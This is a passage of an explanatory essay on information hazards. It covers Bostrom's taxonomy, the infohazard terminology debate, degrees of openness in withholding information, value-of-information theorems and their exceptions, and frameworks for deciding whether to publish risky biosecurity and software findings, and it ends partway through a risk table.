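# Information hazards and whether managing them requires indirect or secretive communication

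## What an information hazard is and what counts as straightforward communication

An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a standard example, because biologists can use it to study the disease but someone else might use it to cause an outbreak. People who work on biosecurity or artificial intelligence use the term when deciding whether to publish a finding, share it with a few colleagues or keep it to themselves. These decisions also raise the ethical question of how open a person must be when withholding information.

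An information hazard is usually defined as a risk that comes from the "dissemination or the potential dissemination" of true information which "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Both the term and the definition come from *Information Hazards* (2011), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Societies already withhold some information deliberately in many settings. Courts shield jurors from some kinds of evidence, drug trials don't tell patients who receives the placebo, and voters mark their ballots in secret. Bostrom treats such cases as accepted exceptions to a general preference for knowledge.

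Information can be a hazard without causing harm, because the definition requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to the concept in 2020, gives the example of writing a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group suggests a weaker label, "potential information hazard", for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm but the possibility is worth considering. Without a limit like this, the label "information hazard" would apply to all biological research.

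Information can be hazardous to someone even if it does no harm on balance. When the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the result may be entirely good for society, and Bostrom would not call it a risk from society's point of view, but it is still an information hazard for the criminal. A job applicant who loses to a better-informed rival is also harmed by the rival's knowledge, even though the rival meant her no harm.

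Bostrom sets aside false information because it is obvious how it can cause harm, as when someone believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe. He also sets aside commands. A dictator who orders an invasion does harm by speaking, but the harm comes from giving the order, not from any fact it conveys.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, which separates his subject from most of what governments discuss as harmful information. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a report on the regulation of false information, uses "misinformation" for falsehoods spread without malice and "disinformation" for falsehoods spread to deceive. It adds "malinformation", which is genuine information that someone uses to attack a person, for instance through harassment. Malinformation only partly overlaps with Bostrom's concept because it requires an attacker. A virologist who publishes a sequence in good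 faith spreads no malinformation but may still create an information hazard.

### How Bostrom sorts the hazards

Bostrom classifies information hazards both by the form in which information is transferred and by the damage it does. He distinguishes six forms, or "modes", of transfer. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. The idea that nuclear fission could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a capable team needs, and every rival learns from a successful test that such a bomb can be built. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information, even if it is already published. If a country's defence experts talk mostly about viral attacks, an enemy with countless possible weapons to consider learns which to investigate first.

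The remaining modes convey information less directly. Bostrom's template hazard arises when people copy a bad role model, often without noticing. A signaling hazard arises when an act reveals something about the person who performs it. For example, able scholars may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves, leaving an important field unstudied. An evocation hazard comes from how something is described. A vivid account of an event can trigger states of mind that a dry report would not.

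How well withholding works depends on the type of hazard. An editor can deal with a data hazard by cutting the data and printing the rest. Cutting detail does little against an idea hazard, because a one-sentence summary already contains the idea. Cuts may backfire against an attention hazard, since a visible gap in a text also draws attention to the subject. An evocation hazard may require only plainer prose, without withholding any information.

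Bostrom's classification by effect is longer, with more than twenty types and subtypes under six headings. The table lists some of them, each with one of his examples.

| What is at risk | Some of Bostrom's types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's position against an adversary | Enemy, competitiveness, commitment and knowing-too-much hazards | A burglar learns where the money is and when the owner comes home |
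| Social organization and markets | Norm, information asymmetry, unveiling and recognition hazards | Buyers of health insurance know their genetic risks, insurers do not, and the market shrinks |
| Sound judgment | Ideological, temptation, role model and biasing hazards | A recovering alcoholic reads a loving account of a fine wine |
| Valuable states and activities | Disappointment, spoiler, mindset and belief-constituted value hazards | A dying mother hears that her son has fallen in a war |
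| Information technology systems | Infrastructure failure and infrastructure misuse hazards | A state database works exactly as designed, for a later and worse government |
| Safety in the face of technical progress | Development hazard | Basic physics lays the groundwork for nuclear weapons |

Bostrom's scheme covers both spoilers and hydrogen bombs. This breadth suits his purpose of drawing attention to harms that people overlook. He does not estimate how common or serious the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, and he says that doing nothing is often the best response to an information hazard. His catalogue therefore supports the modest conclusion that true information can do damage in many ways, but it gives no reason to suppress any particular fact.

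### The dispute over the word

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI, took up the concept under the shorter name "infohazard" but came to disagree about what the word meant. GreaterWrong's *Information Hazards*, a copy of the forum's topic page, describes an infohazard as true information that could harm people or other sentient beings who know it or live among those who do. This definition treats the information itself as the hazard, whereas Bostrom spoke of a risk from spreading it. The page's two examples involve different kinds of harm. One is a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage, which would endanger the neighbours, and the other is an idea that causes great mental harm.

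Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose essays shaped the forum, argued in July 2022 that members should stop using "infohazard" for information that is collectively destructive. He wanted to reserve the word for the stranger case of information a person would rather not hear for her own sake, such as the ending of a novel she is halfway through. A simple recipe for a nuclear weapon, by contrast, would not harm the average person who learned it, and might even benefit her, but it would be dangerous if many people had it. Yudkowsky worried that using one word for both would make ordinary dangerous facts seem uncanny, as if they harmed anyone who knew them.

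The discussion produced a new word, "exfohazard", for information that, like the recipe, harms others when it spreads. Some writers adopted it, and GreaterWrong lists posts with the word in their titles from December 2022, December 2023 and February 2025. The older usage also continued. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, the AI company Conjecture published its "Internal Infohazard Policy".

Others had already defended Bostrom's wider sense. Convergence Analysis called it a misunderstanding to limit the term to information that harms the knower, and suggested "knowledge hazard" or "direct information hazard" for that narrower group. The question rarely comes up in biosecurity. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, an article on the misuse of biological research, adopts Bostrom's definition and applies it to a shift in the field, where information about organisms now causes more concern than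 the physical samples. Bostrom's sense came first and is established in professional use, and a writer can keep it while using "exfohazard" for the part that matters most in decisions about publishing.

A more serious ambiguity remains with either word. Calling something an information hazard, in Bostrom's sense, means only that it may harm someone, but a listener can easily hear the stronger claim that everyone has reason to want it suppressed. One of Bostrom's own examples shows the difference. In 1932 Stalin's wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, apparently killed herself, and the authorities attributed her death to appendicitis. The truth threatened to embarrass the regime, and it endangered the people who knew it. A court later condemned to death two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate, in a trial that was supposedly about something else. By Bostrom's definition, the true cause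 of death was an information hazard both to the regime and to those who knew it, but it does not follow that the Soviet public was better off not knowing.

In a laboratory or a company, "that is an infohazard" may also mean either that a fact would help someone commit murder or only that it would embarrass a manager. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Anyone who hears the word used to argue for silence can reasonably ask who would be harmed by disclosure, and whether the people who aren't told would agree to the secrecy if they understood what kind of information was being withheld.

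### From full publication to deception

Someone who holds hazardous information has more options than sharing it or keeping quiet. These options form a rough scale based on how well other people can tell what she has withheld.

The most open form of communication is full publication, where a scientist releases a finding together with the methods and data that let others check it. The next most open is declared withholding, where the scientist leaves something out, says so, and gives a reason. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a 2018 article, includes a small example. After a passage on dangerous technical information, it notes the "deliberate absence of citations" and explains that each new link to public but hazardous details makes them easier for everyone to find. Readers may think this excessive, but they know that the references are missing and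 why, so they can argue with the decision.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more formal version. Under its protocol, a committee with members from outside the study signs a record of each restriction. The record states who could misuse the material and how, how much harm is plausible, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure applies, and when the committee will review the restriction. It omits the dangerous content. The record is meant to keep an exception for infohazards from becoming a cover for "selective opacity".

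Selective disclosure means telling some people and not others. For example, a firm may explain a process to engineers bound by non-disclosure agreements but not to its competitors. Undeclared silence is more secretive because outsiders have no sign that there is anything to ask about. The chemist Henry Cavendish did not share important discoveries with his fellow scientists, and a contemporary who read only his published work could not have known what was missing.

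Hiding a meaning is less straightforward than staying silent. The purest form of hidden meaning is steganography, which conceals a message inside something that looks innocent. For example, a sender can alter some of the pixels in a photograph of a beach to encode a text, and an ordinary viewer will see only the beach. Esoteric writing gives most readers a surface (exoteric) meaning and a few careful readers another (esoteric) one. Deception, in which the speaker asserts what she believes to be false, is the least straightforward, and Alliluyeva's death certificate is an example.

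Communication is straightforward when a person says what she believes in plain terms to whoever asks, and says so when she leaves something out. Full publication and declared withholding both meet this standard. Selective disclosure meets it if outsiders can find out that a restricted circle exists and that they are not in it. A researcher who shows a result to three friends and lets everyone else suppose she has found nothing is practicing undeclared silence instead. Silence fails the standard when the audience has reason to take an account as complete. Nobody can announce every omission, and a physicist who leaves her medical history out of a paper on magnets misleads no one, but if she leaves out the one experiment that went wrong, her readers get a false picture even though every sentence is true. Hidden meaning and deception fail the standard because both depend on the audience mistaking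 what it is getting.

The scale measures how well the audience can notice a gap in what they are told, ask about it and allow for it. It doesn't measure how much information is withheld. Someone may openly refuse to discuss an entire discovery, while the message in the holiday photograph may be a birthday greeting. The scale also doesn't rank acts from better to worse. Lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding may be more defensible than publishing a weapon design.

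### What science expects

Scientists have particular reasons to care about that ability. The American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that he inferred from scientists' habits, their writings and their indignation when a colleague broke the rules:

- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, whatever the race, nationality or standing of the person who makes it.
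- "Communism": findings belong to the scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only a right to recognition. As BITSS's *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos* explains, scientists now prefer "communality", to avoid the political association.
- Disinterestedness: the institution rewards honest work and punishes fraud, so that scientists with all sorts of private motives behave as if they had no stake in the answer.
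- Organized skepticism: scientists suspend judgment and examine every belief by evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions hold sacred.

Communality bears most directly on secrecy, which Merton called its "antithesis". His example is Cavendish, whose talent and perhaps modesty colleagues could admire. But Merton thought the modesty was misplaced, and wrote that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even without an ulterior motive. He was describing what scientists expected of one another in 1942. According to a note added later to the essay, the explosion at Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work. Merton does not discuss in the essay whether the norm should bend when a finding is dangerous.

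The norms also depend on one another. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to results being public and open to testing by fellow experts, which requires scientists to share them. When scientists withhold part of a result and say so, colleagues cannot test that part, but they know what is missing and can discount any claim that rests on it. If scientists withhold it without saying so, colleagues may keep building on a result whose weak point they have never seen. Bostrom adds that exceptions can weaken the norm of truthful reporting, and he counts this danger among the information hazards.

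Anyone who claims that information hazards call for indirect or secretive communication has to establish two things. The first is that some true information should be withheld, when the alternatives include publishing it anyway, explaining it more fully so that a half-truth does less harm, presenting it in a less inflammatory form, or never doing the research. The second is that the withholding must itself be concealed. Someone who accepts the first but not the second can withhold information and say openly that she is doing so. To argue for more secrecy than that, an opponent has to show that saying "I am leaving something out" would sometimes reveal too much. Bostrom gives a reason to think it might: an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden information is worth having.

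## How true information does harm

True information can do harm, despite a mathematical result that seems to rule out the case for withholding it. The result is that a rational person deciding alone can never expect to do worse by first looking at free information, but it rests on assumptions that often fail in practice.

### Why free information should not hurt

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, in answer to a puzzle about evidence. A gambler may estimate a horse's chance of winning from the little she knows now, then reach a different estimate after reading about the jockey and the track. Both estimates may be correct given the evidence behind them, so the puzzle is why she should prefer to bet on the better-informed one. Good's answer was that she can expect to choose better bets. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes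 earlier versions of the argument, including an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes to the person choosing, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. According to Good's theorem, if she can make a free observation before choosing, her expected utility is at least as high when she makes it as when she doesn't. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that an observation is free only if it takes no money or time and doesn't make her miss other opportunities, so nobody has to read everything on a subject before writing about it.

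Their example is a $1 bet on a horse called Red Rum, which brings a profit of $1 if he wins. Suppose the gambler thinks he has an even chance. Her average profit is then zero whether she bets or stays out. A tipster offers her a free forecast. She expects him to predict a win half the time, and she thinks Red Rum has a 70% chance if the tipster predicts a win and a 30% chance if he predicts a loss. The table shows what each plan contributes to her average profit, weighted by the one-half chance of each forecast.

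| Plan | Tipster predicts a win | Tipster predicts a loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | +20 cents | −20 cents | 0 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only if the tipster predicts a win | +20 cents | 0 | +20 cents |

A gambler who listens can take the better entry in each column. One who doesn't listen must pick "always" or "never" and accept both entries in that row. Good's proof generalizes this. Let f(j, k) stand for the probability of observing result k, multiplied by the expected utility of act j once she has observed it. Then, whatever the numbers,

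Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is the expected utility of observing first, then choosing the best act for each result. The right side is the expected utility of choosing one act in advance. Choosing separately for each result can't do worse, because she could choose the same act every time. It does better unless a single act is best whatever she observes. The theorem shows only that observing first is better on average. The tip may still mislead her, since Red Rum loses three times in ten when the tipster predicts a win.

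The statistician David Blackwell reached a more general result by comparing sources of information. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) counts one experiment as more informative than another if it lets a person do at least as well in every possible decision. The paper shows that an experiment passes this test if adding random noise to its results could simulate the other experiment. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953) proves that the two conditions are equivalent, even for experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes. QuantEcon's lecture notes, *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, state that everyone who revises her beliefs by the rules of probability can expect to do at least as well with the more informative source.

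These results assume that the person chooses alone and reasons perfectly about what she sees. They also assume that looking changes nothing except her beliefs.

### When other people respond

The theorem covers only the person who learns. If a country's enemy learns how to build a new weapon, the enemy can expect to gain at the country's expense. Bostrom points out that countries create this problem for themselves through military research, because designs leak and the inventor may later have to fight against its own invention. He suggests that the United States might be wise not to pursue electromagnetic pulse weapons, because it relies so heavily on electronics that they would help its adversaries more.

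A person's own knowledge can also hurt her when other people respond to it. Blackmail doesn't work on a target who doesn't know that the blackmailer has compromising material. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver in a blindfold can't judge when to swerve, so a rational opponent will swerve first. If she could see the road, he could wait for her to swerve.

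In both of Bostrom's examples, the harm depends on what the other person knows. The opponent has to see the blindfold, and the blackmailer has to know that his target has received the threat. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) argued that game theorists had misdescribed such cases by comparing two different games. He placed both games inside one larger game, in which players are uncertain about what the others know. If only one player then receives better information, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium, where each player responds as well as possible to the others.

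Public information can leave every player worse off. Suppose two people guess the colour of a face-down card, and the second player hears the first player's guess before answering. If they give the same answer, they get $2 each. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best to contradict the first, and each can expect $3. If someone turns the card over beforehand, both name the true colour and each gets $2.

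*I Don't Want to Know!* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples of games in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. *Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) finds that the effect depends on whether the players agree about the best outcome. If one outcome is best for everyone, the players can still reach it as an equilibrium when they know more. If they disagree about which outcome is best, there is always some game with the same range of payoffs in which a player would prefer everyone to know less.

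### News that destroys insurance

Early news can also ruin a bargain that depends on uncertainty. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed this for markets. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100 and know that one of them, with equal probability, will lose everything. Both dislike risk, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what she ends up with. If they agree to share the surviving harvest, each gets 50 for certain, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

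Now suppose a forecaster announces whose field will fail before the farmers have signed. The farmer with the safe field no longer has a reason to share, so she keeps 100 and her neighbour gets nothing. Before the announcement, each farmer has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, so her expected utility is 5. The total harvest is unchanged, but both farmers have lost their insurance. Each would give up as much as 25 of her assured 50 to keep the forecaster quiet, since a certain 25 also has a utility of 5. Hirshleifer concluded that a whole community of risk-averse traders would likewise pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they trade.

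The forecast does no harm if the farmers have already signed, and Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have traded before the news arrives. The loss also depends on whether anyone can use the news. If the warning allowed the unlucky farmer to rescue more than about 17 of her 100, both farmers would be better off with the forecast than with the insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, combines these effects in a model where public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but leaves them less able to insure one another. Under some conditions, the lost insurance outweighs the added protection.

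Bostrom applies the same reasoning to politics. Wealthy people may support a welfare system partly because they or their grandchildren could need it one day. Their support might weaken if they knew for certain that they never would.

### Following the car in front

People can also make the same mistake by learning from one another. Bostrom imagines hundreds of fans driving to the Glastonbury music festival who reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver dimly remembers the way, and each memory has a 2/3 chance of being correct. The first two cars turn right. The third driver remembers the way as left, but two memories outweigh one, so right still has a 2/3 chance of being correct and he turns right as well. His turn doesn't depend on his memory, so the fourth driver learns nothing from it and faces the same choice. Everyone behind them turns right too. Economists call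 this an information cascade.

The first two drivers both remember the wrong way with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and in that case every fan gets lost. Bostrom gives only this figure, but the full risk is higher because a wrong cascade can also start later. With probability 4/9, the first two cars turn in different directions, and the third driver has only his own memory to guide him. If a driver facing a tie follows his own memory, each new pair of cars starts a wrong cascade with probability 1/9, a correct one with probability 4/9, and neither with probability 4/9. The probability that a wrong cascade eventually forms is therefore 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or 1/5.

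In thick fog, no driver could see the car in front, and about two-thirds of the fans would find the festival. That would be enough for it to go ahead, and the rest could follow the sound of the music. In clear weather the drivers have more true information, but there is a one-in-five risk that almost nobody arrives.

Good's theorem still holds for each driver. Someone far back in the queue who follows the others turns the correct way with probability 4/5, compared with 2/3 if he relies on memory, so he gains by looking. The group loses because the other drivers never learn what he remembers. Hiding the other cars would be a crude remedy. If hundreds of drivers could compare memories instead of watching each other turn, the majority would almost certainly be right.

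### Imperfect minds

Real people also fall short of the theorem's ideal reasoner. They sometimes give in to temptation instead of choosing the act they think best, and they copy bad examples. Bostrom cites the "Werther" effect, named after a wave of suicides that followed Goethe's 1774 novel, and notes that several studies have linked media reports of prominent suicides to later imitation.

Bias can keep people from revising their beliefs correctly when they learn something true. In one experiment that Bostrom describes, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number on the wheel tended to give a higher estimate. Learning a true but irrelevant fact had made their estimates less accurate.

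When information causes distress, learning it does harm, so it isn't free in the sense the theorem requires. Bostrom gives the example of a dying mother who will spend her last days in agony if a letter about her son's death arrives quickly, but will die in peace if it is late. He doesn't conclude that someone should withhold the letter. She may need to change her will, and on some moral theories a life is worse if the person doesn't know the truth about what matters most in it, even if the ignorance is pleasant.

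Even a flawless reasoner may be misled if she can't tell exactly what she has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with an unmarked face and a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions. At a glance, she can locate the hand only to within one position on either side. If it points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she becomes about 67% confident that the number is even when it is odd. Likewise, if the number is even, she becomes about 67% confident that it is odd.

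Someone then offers her two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the number is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. She would refuse both without looking, but she knows in advance that if she looks, she will buy the one that loses. The example relies on the disputed claim that a person can receive evidence without knowing precisely what that evidence is. Ahmed and Salow argue that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on rejecting that claim. For decisions about publishing, though, temptation, bias and distress matter much more than examples like the unmarked clock.

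### Does "hazard" just mean conflict?

In many of these cases, one person's gain is another's loss. Jessica Taylor, another contributor to LessWrong, argued in 2021 that when someone calls a fact an "infohazard", the most likely explanation is that people's interests conflict, perhaps without anyone saying so. Her reason was that an ideal reasoner can't expect to lose by learning something.

Taylor went through 33 types of hazard in Bostrom's paper. She judged that 12 were plainly adversarial and that another nine involved differing interests, or conflict that was arguable or arose only in some cases. The other 12 generally depended on people not being perfectly rational. She acknowledged that the count proved little by itself, because the examples might not be representative.

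She also tried to construct a case in which people with the same goal all do worse by knowing more. Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't contact each other. They know of only one café, so both go there. If both see a billboard for another, they may end up in different places. Taylor found even this example fragile, because the billboard causes trouble only if the cafés are about equally good. Both would choose the new café if it were much better and ignore it if it were much worse. The result of Scarsini and colleagues partly supports her, since Alice and Bob agree about what would be best. But the result shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and Alice and Bob may fail to find it.

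Taylor was especially suspicious of people who withhold information from others to protect them. Such people must have chosen to learn the information themselves, and Taylor had rarely if ever heard of one regretting it. Cult leaders often tell followers that they aren't ready for certain knowledge, and the followers can't check this without having that knowledge. Taylor thought that someone who calls information hazardous is usually taking a side, and that listeners should work out who is worse off when it is withheld.

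Her argument is strong against secrecy that supposedly protects the person kept uninformed, but weaker when secrecy protects other people. Yudkowsky's more realistic example in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* is the DNA sequence of smallpox, which he would rather nobody knew. Withholding it serves almost everyone's interests against those of would-be mass murderers, and nobody needs to conceal that conflict.

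Other hazards can arise without an adversary. Bostrom distinguishes technologies likely to cause a severe accident from those that strengthen an enemy. A laboratory that repeats a dangerous experiment with too little protection doesn't want an outbreak any more than its neighbours do. A careless company may not want an accident either, even if it saves money by taking risks that fall mostly on others. Information can also harm the person who learns it. Taylor allows for this as an exception that applies when people depart from ideal rationality, but people often do so in ordinary life.

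The example of the two farmers is a further problem for her view. Their interests conflict once the forecast is out, but beforehand both would pay to keep it from being released. A forecaster who says nothing until they have signed serves them both. Conflicting interests therefore don't settle whether secrecy is fair, because people may agree in advance to remain ignorant.

### Why the audience matters

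Much of the harm in these examples depends on who learns a fact and when. The smallpox sequence is dangerous only if certain people get it, and the forecast that would ruin the farmers' bargain is harmless once they have signed. Telling only some people is attractive because a writer who could choose her readers might keep most of the benefit of publishing and avoid most of the harm.

Sharing information with only some people can also harm those left out. Hirshleifer showed that a person who alone knows the future can make large profits even when the community gains nothing, in which case the profits come at other people's expense. Suppose the forecaster tells only one farmer, and her neighbour suspects nothing. If the informed farmer's field is going to fail, she signs the agreement and gets 50. If her field is safe, she makes an excuse not to sign and keeps 100. Her expected utility rises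 to about 8.54, while her neighbour's falls to about 3.54, below the 5 each would have had if the forecast had been public.

The neighbour does better if she knows that the other farmer has seen the forecast, even if she never sees it herself. She can then treat an offer to share as a sign that her own field is safe, and decline the offer. Her expected utility returns to 5.

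## Deciding whether to publish

A scientist who publishes in an ordinary journal can't choose her readers, so she has to weigh what all of them might do with her result. On safety grounds alone, publishing is worthwhile if protective users, such as vaccine developers, prevent more harm with the result than malicious or careless people cause with it. Only effects that wouldn't have happened anyway count, so publishing a recipe changes little about what terrorists or vaccine developers can do if they already have it.

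A simple formula expresses the comparison. Suppose the result would let protective users prevent b units of harm each year and let other people cause h units. If the scientist stays silent, protective users will get the result some other way after Tₚ years on average, and misusers after Tₘ years. Then

gain from publishing now = b × Tₚ − h × Tₘ.

### What silence buys

How long an unpublished result stays secret depends on how quickly other people would find it. If they would find it at a steady rate of 0.5 a year, it would stay secret for two years on average, because the average wait is 1 divided by the rate. The chance that it stays secret for t years is e^(−0.5t), which is 96% for one month, 61% for one year and 8% for five years. That would probably be long enough for a software company to repair a flaw in a month, but not for a laboratory that needs five years to develop a vaccine.

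Publishing can do more harm than good even if someone else would soon find the result, though people often cite early rediscovery as a reason to publish. Suppose b is 3, h is 5, and someone else would find the result in two years and give it to everyone. Publishing now then has a value of 3 × 2 − 5 × 2, or −4. Faster rediscovery would shrink this loss but could never turn it into a gain. Publishing can have a positive value if misusers would find the result sooner than protective users. If misusers need one year and protective users need four, the value is 3 × 4 − 5 × 1, or +7. The formula is crude, since a defence is worth more once an attack is possible, and a delay is worth more if someone uses it to prepare.

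If others are likely to discover the result, it also matters who they are. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accept that publishing does less damage if attackers could find the result themselves. But they argue that a scientist should ignore the chance that a colleague will publish it, and ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every laboratory could justify publishing on the grounds that another would do it anyway.

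Whether colleagues would follow the same rule as the scientist can change the calculation a great deal. Suppose the rediscovery rate is 0.5 per year, with four-fifths of it from colleagues and one-fifth from attackers. If the colleagues would also stay silent, only the attackers' rate of 0.1 counts, and silence gains an average of ten years instead of two. This argument is weaker if some colleagues will publish whatever the field decides. Their publication then has to be counted along with discovery by attackers, because ignoring it would mean giving up the benefits of publishing for very little extra safety.

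Computer security has the best data on rediscovery, because companies record who reports each flaw and when. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates were between 1% and 9%. RAND, an American research organization, studied flaws that were still secret and estimated the chance that two people find the same one at about 5.7% a year. Such a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average, according to a RAND press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint.

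RAND suggested that disclosing a flaw may give only modest protection, since few other people would have found it. Herr and colleagues, by contrast, calculated in the first version of their study that up to a third of the previously unknown flaws that attackers are caught using each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the United States government keeps secret. That figure also depends on an estimate of how many flaws the government holds.

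The data don't fit a steady rate either. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. A steady rate of 0.5 a year would put only about 4% of them in that month. An average rate hides the difference between a flaw that several people are looking for, which may not stay secret for even a month, and one that nobody else notices at first, which may stay secret for years.

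### Whom the result helps

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, by Gregory Lewis and his co-authors, recommends that biologists anticipate hazards before they do the work, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

They recommend thinking ahead partly because a public argument over whether to suppress a finished paper creates an attention hazard. A scientist can judge a project in advance by asking how much it would add to what is already widely available. A weapon may require several pieces of knowledge, and publishing the piece that is hardest to discover helps an attacker most. That piece may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result. Information is also more dangerous if it makes up for something attackers lack, such as money or equipment.

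Lewis and his co-authors usually treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. But caution has drawbacks too. They describe how scientists withheld the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment.

How much the information helps bad actors depends on their number and skill. If a country faces a few highly capable enemies, it can publish results that are easy to discover, because those enemies probably know them already. If it faces many unskilled enemies, publishing even an easy result may give them a step that most of them could never manage alone. A fact that a terrorist can't use may still be dangerous if a government can use it.

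People who mean no harm can also misuse a result. In a guide to biological information hazards on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish consider malicious and careless people separately. They also distinguish giving someone an idea from giving them the details needed to carry it out. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused permission to use it for pest control. Officials believed that farmers had smuggled it in to get rid of rabbits. The farmers already knew from Australia that the disease could do this.

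Following the recommendation to disadvantage bad actors, Lewis and his co-authors look for options between full publication and silence. A journal could check who wants access to sensitive data. Authors could avoid pointing out a possible misuse, or write in jargon that professional scientists understand easily and others don't. These options differ in how straightforward they are. A journal can announce that it checks its readers, but an author who notices a possible misuse and doesn't mention it is withholding information without saying so, and using jargon to keep outsiders from understanding is a mild way of hiding meaning. Lewis and his co-authors accept that each option has drawbacks and that obscurity may stop working as scientific literature becomes easier to understand.

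### Why software and biology may differ

Shevlane and Dafoe break the same comparison into more detailed factors. The factors for attackers are whether they could find the knowledge without help, whether they would read and understand the publication, and how much else they would need. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call being in a "Goldilocks zone". A scientist can change who is in that zone by choosing what to release, since a theoretical insight mostly helps experts, while ready-made code helps people who couldn't have written it.

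For defenders, the important factors are whether they already knew of the danger, how many people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to put in place. The table gives Shevlane and Dafoe's main examples.

| Published knowledge | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it out through automatic updates |
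| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the locks, one building at a time |
| How to make a novel virus | Develop a vaccine or treatment, if one is possible |
| How to enrich uranium | Very little, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker |

Software researchers therefore have a reasonable case for publishing flaws once the manufacturer has had time to prepare a patch. The case is weaker for a virus with no available vaccine, because publication protects people mainly by leading to a fix. Locksmiths accused the researcher who published the master-key method in 2003 of being irresponsible, but he was following a custom from computer security, his own field, where it made sense because repairs are cheap.

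Even in software, where disclosing flaws is customary, the benefit is uncertain. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, examined whether programs improve as people find and fix their flaws. The data couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years, which would mean that each repair barely reduces the number left. Defenders may also be too slow, since a patch protects only those who install it before they are attacked. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) cites a report in which the security company Rapid7 found that attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

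Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because artificial intelligence researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security. When OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 text generators in 2019, critics replied that openness would help people defend themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison held, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a scientist could accept their conclusion and still publish.

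### Turning the comparison into a procedure

The Meselson Center at RAND, which works on biological threats, has tried to turn these considerations into a routine. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a questionnaire that the center's researchers would complete for each project. The team searched the literature, found 438 peer-reviewed publications and 104 other reports, and screened them for relevance. They then consulted RAND experts and tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and on the kind of work the center does.

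The questionnaire has 26 questions in two forms. Researchers submit the first form, which has ten questions, with their project proposal. They say whether the work could create a new hazard or worsen an old one, who might exploit it and how badly, and what benefits the world would lose if nobody did the research. They answer the other 16 questions within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint, when they know more about what they might find. Before publishing, they go through both forms again. The first form usually takes less than half an hour and the second about an hour.

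Some of the later answers become scores from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of harm and for its consequences. A five-by-five grid then places the project in one of four risk groups.

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed with the research |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous content such as methods or sensitive data |
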